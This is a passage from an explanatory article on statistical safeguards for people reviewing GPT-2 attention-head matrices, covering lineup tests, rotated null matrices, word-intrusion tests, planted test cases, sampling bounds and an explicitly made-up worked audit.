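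A full matrix has so many rows that chance alone can make some of them appear to have a theme. Suppose a reviewer finds four chess terms among the top 30 tokens of one row, and GPT-2's vocabulary contains about 50 such terms. For a row and a theme chosen in advance, the probability of this happening by chance is about 3 in 100 million. But GPT-2's OV matrices have 7.2 million rows, and a well-read person might recognise 10,000 themes as narrow as chess, so chance would produce about 1,900 equally unlikely matches. To interpret the chess terms, one has to know how many rows the reviewer looked at and how many themes they would have noticed. A person reading by eye can rarely supply the second number.

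## Which safeguards reduce both kinds of error?

Reviewers can look for themes in data that contain none, without having to list every theme they would have noticed. If they find as many there as in the real matrix, their finds in the real matrix are weak evidence. They can also hide known patterns in the real data and count how many they miss.

### The lineup

Wickham, Cook and colleagues (2010), in *Graphical Inference for Infovis*, describe a test that works like a police lineup:

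1. Generate 19 sets of data from a null model.
2. Draw a picture of each, draw the real data in the same way, and put the real picture in a random position among the others.
3. Ask someone who has never seen the real data which picture looks most different.

If the real data are no different from the null data, the viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real data's picture. The person running the test shouldn't know the right answer either, to avoid giving it away. A wrong pick is not evidence that the real data contain no structure.

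With five reviewers who choose independently, the chance that two or more pick the real picture is

1 − 0.95⁵ − 5 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴ = 0.023

or 2.3%. Wickham and colleagues print this formula with the inequality reversed, which would give the chance of two or fewer correct picks, 99.9%. *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015) has the right version.

However, reviewers who look at the same 20 pictures do not choose independently, because a striking null picture may attract several votes. In an example from *Human Factors Influencing Visual Statistical Inference* (Majumder, Hofmann and Cook, 2014), 12 of 72 people picked the real picture. The p-value would be about 0.0002 if their choices were independent, but it is 0.0077 after adjusting for the shared pictures. *Statistical significance calculations for scenarios in visual inference* (Vanderplas, Röttger and colleagues,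 2021) provides a calculation that allows some null pictures to be more eye-catching than others.

A small review can avoid the problem by requiring at least three correct picks out of five. Only one picture can get three of the five votes, so if the real picture is no different from the rest, its chance of getting them is at most 5%, however similar the reviewers' tastes are. If only two correct picks are required, the limit is 10%, because two pictures can get two votes each.

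### How well do people do in lineups?

Majumder and colleagues combined ten online experiments with 2,321 participants. The difficulty of the lineup mattered far more than who was looking at it. On a lineup of average difficulty, a young American woman with a graduate degree would pick the real picture about 38% of the time, compared with 34% for one who had only finished high school. In three experiments, people got faster as they judged ten lineups in a row, but only one experiment showed any sign that they also became more accurate.

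People took about 45 seconds per lineup on average. At that speed, a reviewer could look at one lineup for each of GPT-2's 288 token-pair matrices in under four hours.

Li, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests*, compared lineups with standard statistical tests. They used plots of residuals, the differences between the data and a fitted model's predictions. Residuals from a good model show no pattern. They planted either a curve or an uneven spread in the real plot of each lineup and collected 7,974 judgements from 443 people. Their main comparison used the lineups with evenly spread predictions, and 11 people judged each of these lineups.

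| Flaw in the real plot | Standard test detected it | People detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Curve | 69% | 32% |
| Uneven spread | 76% | 56% |

People detected only one flaw that the matching test missed. Li and colleagues see people's lower sensitivity as an advantage, because the weakest flaws would hardly affect conclusions. That is reasonable for someone checking a regression, but an auditor looking for rare, harmful entries would have to count those flaws as misses.

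The tests also had an advantage because each was designed for the flaw it had to find. Each usually missed the other kind of flaw unless that flaw was strong, and the test for curves, at its usual setting, did much worse on a curve with many bends. People, however, did not need to know which flaw to expect. For a token-pair matrix, this suggests using a computer to test for any pattern that someone can define, and lineups to look for patterns that nobody has thought of. But reviewers can find only what the picture shows, and a single dangerous row would be invisible in a picture of a whole GPT-2 matrix.

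### Can colour show what is noise?

Lineups would be less necessary if a single picture could show which patterns are reliable. *Colour Blinded by the Noise* (Mason, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of doing this. The researchers showed 137 people plates like those in colour-blindness tests. Each plate had about 1,000 dots, a fifth of which formed a digit, and each dot's colour stood for a value. The researchers varied how much the digit differed from its background and how uncertain each dot's value was. A good display should make the digit harder to see as the values become more uncertain.

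One common design, which uses duller colours for less certain values, had no detectable effect on how easily people saw the digit compared with a display that left out uncertainty. Two other designs showed 50 random draws from each dot's range of possible values, either as small pixels or blended into one colour. With these, the digit became harder to see as uncertainty grew, roughly in line with statistical tests, although the change was too gradual. People reported a digit in only about 3% of the plates that contained pure noise.

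The entries of a token-pair matrix have no measurement error, because the weights determine them exactly. But when a pixel averages 630 entries, the reviewer can't tell whether they are similar or vary widely. Showing a sample of the entries instead of their average might help, though Mason and colleagues did not test matrices. The reviewer would still need a null model to tell whether a pattern came from training.

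### Building null matrices

The choice of null model determines what a lineup can show:

| Null matrix | What it keeps | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| The real entries in random order | The values of the entries | Are the entries arranged in any way at all? |
| Product of two random 50,257 × 64 matrices | Size and rank | Is there more structure than low rank alone produces? |
| The real head with a random rotation between its value and output weights | Rank, trained embeddings, and the directions the head reads and writes | Does the head link particular inputs to particular outputs? |
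| The same head before training | The model's design | Did training produce the pattern? |
| The same head partway through training | What the model had learned by then | When did the pattern appear? |

A matrix with shuffled entries is too easy to tell from a real one, since even a head with random weights has much stronger blocks than its shuffled version. Maps present a similar problem, because neighbouring areas in a real map of incomes or crime tend to be alike. Beecham, Dykes and colleagues (2017), in *Map LineUps*, point out that maps with randomly scattered values look implausible, so picking out the real map reveals little about it. They recommend null maps in which neighbouring areas are about as similar as in typical maps of that kind.

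For a claim about what a head does, the rotation is usually the most useful choice. In the made-up head for countries and capitals, each token has two numbers that describe what the head takes from it. Rotating these by 90 degrees turns "France" from (2, −1) into (1, 2) and gives this table:

| Attended token | France | Paris | Japan | Tokyo | in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
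| Paris | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Japan | −2 | −4 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Tokyo | −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| in | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After the rotation, "France" promotes "Tokyo" most, so the link between countries and their own capitals is gone. But every row still changes each capital twice as much as its country. This second pattern comes from the output tokens' vectors, so a reviewer would be wrong to report it as something the head had learned.

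It is also easy to find differences from an untrained model, because training changes nearly everything. Partly trained copies are more informative, but developers don't always release them. A few copies from the same training run can't give a p-value, because they are not random draws from a null model.

Each null matrix has to go through every step that the real one did, including any search for the most striking pattern. Majumder and colleagues describe a soybean experiment in which the researchers plotted the gene whose activity differed most between two types of plant. To make each null plot, they randomly assigned the samples to groups and again picked the gene with the largest difference. A reviewer who shows the strongest block in a real matrix should also show the strongest block in each null matrix. If the reviewer reorders the real matrix's rows and columns, the software should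 find a new order for each null matrix too.

Reviewers who look at many pictures need a further correction. Savvides, Henelius and colleagues (2019), in *Significance of Patterns in Data Visualisations*, multiply p-values by 2 for the first view of the data, 4 for the second, 8 for the third and so on. This limits the chance of any false finding, however many views the analyst examines. The correction is severe for lineups, because with one reviewer and 20 pictures the uncorrected p-value can't fall below 0.05, so the corrected value for the second view would be at least 0.2.

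Savvides and colleagues also add each finding to the null model before looking for the next one. After confirming that a head links countries to capitals, for example, a reviewer could keep the singular pieces that carry this link and rotate only the rest. Anything that still stood out would be a separate pattern.

Computers can compare far more null matrices than people can. *Utilizing Distance Metrics on Lineups* (Roy Chowdhury, Cook and colleagues, 2018) calculates a distance between plots and uses it to compare the real plot with 1,000 or more null plots. *Automated Assessment of Residual Plots with Computer Vision Models* (2024) uses an image-recognition model to score the plots. With 999 null matrices, the p-value can be as low as 0.001, but the reviewer then depends on what the distance or the image model can detect.

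### Finding the word that doesn't belong

Word intrusion tests whether a list of words has a theme that people can recognise. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, invented it for topic models, which sort the vocabulary of a collection of documents into topics. For each topic, they:

1. Took the five most probable words.
2. Added an intruder, a word that was improbable in this topic but probable in another, so that it wouldn't stand out just for being rare.
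3. Shuffled the six words and asked eight people which one did not belong.

Most people quickly find "apple" among "dog", "cat", "horse", "pig" and "cow". If the other five words had nothing in common, people would have to guess and would be right about one time in six. Their answer can be wrong, unlike a theme that a reviewer invents for a list.

Chang and colleagues trained three kinds of topic model on newspaper and encyclopedia articles. The kind that usually predicted unseen documents best produced the topics people found hardest to recognise. Across all the models, those that predicted better tended to have less recognisable topics. Topic models are much simpler than language models, but the result is a reason not to assume that an accurate model has parts people can understand.

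The test also exposed flaws in individual topics. One topic contained "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight people chose "taxis" as the intruder, although it was one of the topic's own words.

Automatic scores take less work than human review, but they can differ from people's judgments. In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) used six methods to build topics from 16,917 articles on the philosophy of science. Five philosophy students then looked at five words and tried to find the one that didn't belong. The automatic score, coherence, measures how often a topic's words occur near each other in the articles.

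| Method | Coherence | Intruders found |
|---|---|---|
| Top2Vec | 0.72–0.80, the highest | 69%, the lowest |
| BERTopic | 0.52–0.62, the second lowest | 90%, the highest |

The students' results had large uncertainty, and intruders similar in meaning to the topic's words were somewhat harder to find. The same methods still ranked highest and lowest after adjusting for that similarity. A reviewer therefore can't assume that lists scoring highly on measures such as Miyashita's cluster score for tokens will make sense to people.

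Prouteau and colleagues also introduced a test that could help check biclusters. People see eight words and decide whether they come from one topic or two. If an algorithm has merged two blocks of tokens, people should often see two groups. This task was harder than word intrusion, and the students agreed with each other much less on it.

Both tests would need changes for tokens. Chang and colleagues removed names because early versions of the task required too much general knowledge, and they told people to ignore spelling and grammar. Token lists contain many names, and the pattern in them is often one of spelling or grammar. A language model could also take part. *Similar but Not Redundant* (2026) uses one for word intrusion and cites earlier findings that its accuracy approaches people's.

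Related tokens have similar vectors, so a token list can pass the test even if the head has learned nothing. The test therefore has to include lists from rotated heads, and only a difference between their success rate and that of the original head's lists is evidence about the head.

### Planting known cases

To measure how much reviewers miss, someone has to hide patterns in the matrix and keep a secret record of where they are. Wickham and colleagues mention that airport X-ray scanners similarly insert pictures of bags with guns, knives or bombs at random, but they don't say how often screeners find them. The closest measurement comes from the hospital where radiologists missed 30% of the cancers that researchers had added.

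A token-pair matrix is the product of two thin matrices, so the organiser can easily plant a block by adding one column to each. One new column holds a 1 for every attended token in the block, the other holds the size of the increase for every output in the block, and both hold 0 elsewhere. This raises every cell in the block by that amount and leaves all other cells unchanged. To plant a single bad row, the organiser includes only one attended token in the block.

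The planted cases should vary in strength and in how obvious they are. If every planted row contains obscenities, a reviewer could have a high detection rate and still miss a toxic compound among ordinary chemicals. Using few cases also makes the estimated detection rate imprecise. A reviewer who finds 24 out of 30 has an observed rate of 80%, but the true rate could be from about 61% to 92%.

Planting many cases makes targets common, so people miss them less often. If one list in ten contains a planted case, the test will probably understate how often reviewers miss bad rows in a matrix where one row in 5,000 is bad. Planting 30 cases, one in every 100 lists, would require reading 3,000 lists, which would take 425 hours.

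False findings need a similar check. In Wickham and colleagues' Rorschach protocol, people describe what they see in null data, and the organiser may include the real data to keep them alert. Their example has nine charts, presented as people's accuracy on nine tasks, that all came from the same flat distribution. Even so, one chart seems to peak at about 70%, and another seems to have a gap between 20 and 30%. A reviewer who reads 30 lists from rotated heads, without knowing which lists those are, will learn how often they name a meaningless theme.

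The same method can help reviewers choose a display. *Variations of Q-Q Plots* (2015) explains how to compare designs by drawing lineups of the same data in each design and counting how often people find the real plot. A reviewer could use planted blocks and planted single cells to compare heat maps in which each pixel shows the average of the entries it covers with heat maps in which it shows the largest.

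### What a random sample can certify

Suppose a reviewer draws 3,000 entries at random from a GPT-2 matrix and finds nothing wrong with any of them. If a fraction p of all entries were bad, the chance of this would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The reviewer can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 0.1% of the entries are bad, but in this matrix that could still be about 2.5 million entries.

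Larger samples help only slowly. To lower the limit to 1,000 bad entries, the reviewer would have to read about 7.6 million entries and find no bad ones. At one entry per second, that would take 88 days without a break. For a 95% chance of reading one particular entry, they would have to read 95% of the matrix, which would take 76 years at the same rate.

The limit also holds only if the reader recognises every bad entry. If the reader catches 80% of planted bad entries, the limit rises from 0.1% to 0.125%, or about 3.2 million entries. If the reader catches 22%, the share of physicians who noticed the misplaced eye examination, the limit rises to about 11 million entries.

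Narrowing a claim to fewer entries is more effective than reading more of them. For example, the top 30 entries of every row total only 1.5 million. If a random sample of 3,000 of these contained no bad entries, the reviewer could estimate that at most about 1,500 of the 1.5 million are bad. This estimate would not cover the rest of the matrix.

If someone can state exactly what to look for, a computer can check every entry in seconds, with no sampling error. A search for listed tokens misses dangerous tokens left off the list, but a person reading a random sample might recognise them. Reviewers need both methods, because a search finds rare cases of a known problem and a sample can reveal common problems that nobody expected.

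### An illustration: reviewing one attention head

The steps below apply these safeguards to the OV matrix of one GPT-2 head. All the results are made up.

1. **Fix the plan.** The reviewers record which copy of the weights and which head they will examine, and centre every row. They publish their main claim before looking at the matrix: for at least 90% of 43 listed countries, the capital is among the ten highest entries in the country's row. They also list ten dangerous outputs.

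2. **Make the null matrices.** A program creates 999 copies of the head, each with a different random rotation.

3. **Run the lineup.** This comes early because the viewers must not have seen the real matrix. The program finds the strongest block of 20 × 20 tokens in the real matrix and in 19 of the rotated ones, and draws each as a labelled picture. Four of five viewers pick the real one. If the real block were no different from the others, the chance of three or more correct picks would be at most 5%.

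4. **Test the claim.** The capital is among the top ten for 40 of the 43 countries, or 93%. No rotated copy gets more than three, so the p-value is 0.001. When the program pairs each country with another country's capital, the real head gets only two matches, so it isn't just promoting the same capitals everywhere.

5. **Search every row for the listed dangers.** Two of the 50,257 rows have at least four of the ten dangerous outputs among their top 100. Some rotated copies have up to three such rows, so the embeddings may be responsible. People still read both rows, since the model could produce those outputs whatever the cause.

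6. **Read a sample.** Two reviewers separately read the top 30 tokens of 300 random rows. An organiser has mixed in 30 rows with planted dangers and 30 rows from rotated heads. At 8.5 minutes each, the 360 lists take each reviewer 51 hours.

   - Neither reviewer finds a dangerous row among the 300 real ones, and together they find 27 of the 30 planted ones. Allowing for this 90% detection rate, up to 1.1% of the rows, or about 560, could still be dangerous.
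   - One reviewer sees a theme in 160 of the real rows and the other in 150. They agree on whether there is a theme in 77% of the rows, compared with 50% expected by chance.
   - They also see themes in about five of the 30 rotated rows. At that rate, about a third of the themes in the real rows could have appeared without anything the head learned.

7. **Check the themes.** Five other people do word intrusion tests on the rows with themes, mixed with rows from rotated heads. The reviewers drop any theme whose intruder most people can't find.

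8. **Test the model.** The reviewers remove the link between countries and capitals from the weights, and check that the model's preference for the right capital falls more than it does after random changes of the same size.

9. **Publish everything.** This includes the plan, the code, the planted cases and every reviewer's answers. The report states that the head links most of the listed countries to their capitals, and that up to 1.1% of the rows could contain dangers like the planted ones. It also states that the reviewers did not examine the QK matrix, and that they searched the full matrix for only ten dangerous outputs.

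The two readers' work takes 102 hours, and the other steps add a few more. Doing the same for the OV matrices of all 144 heads would take about 15,000 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work for one person.
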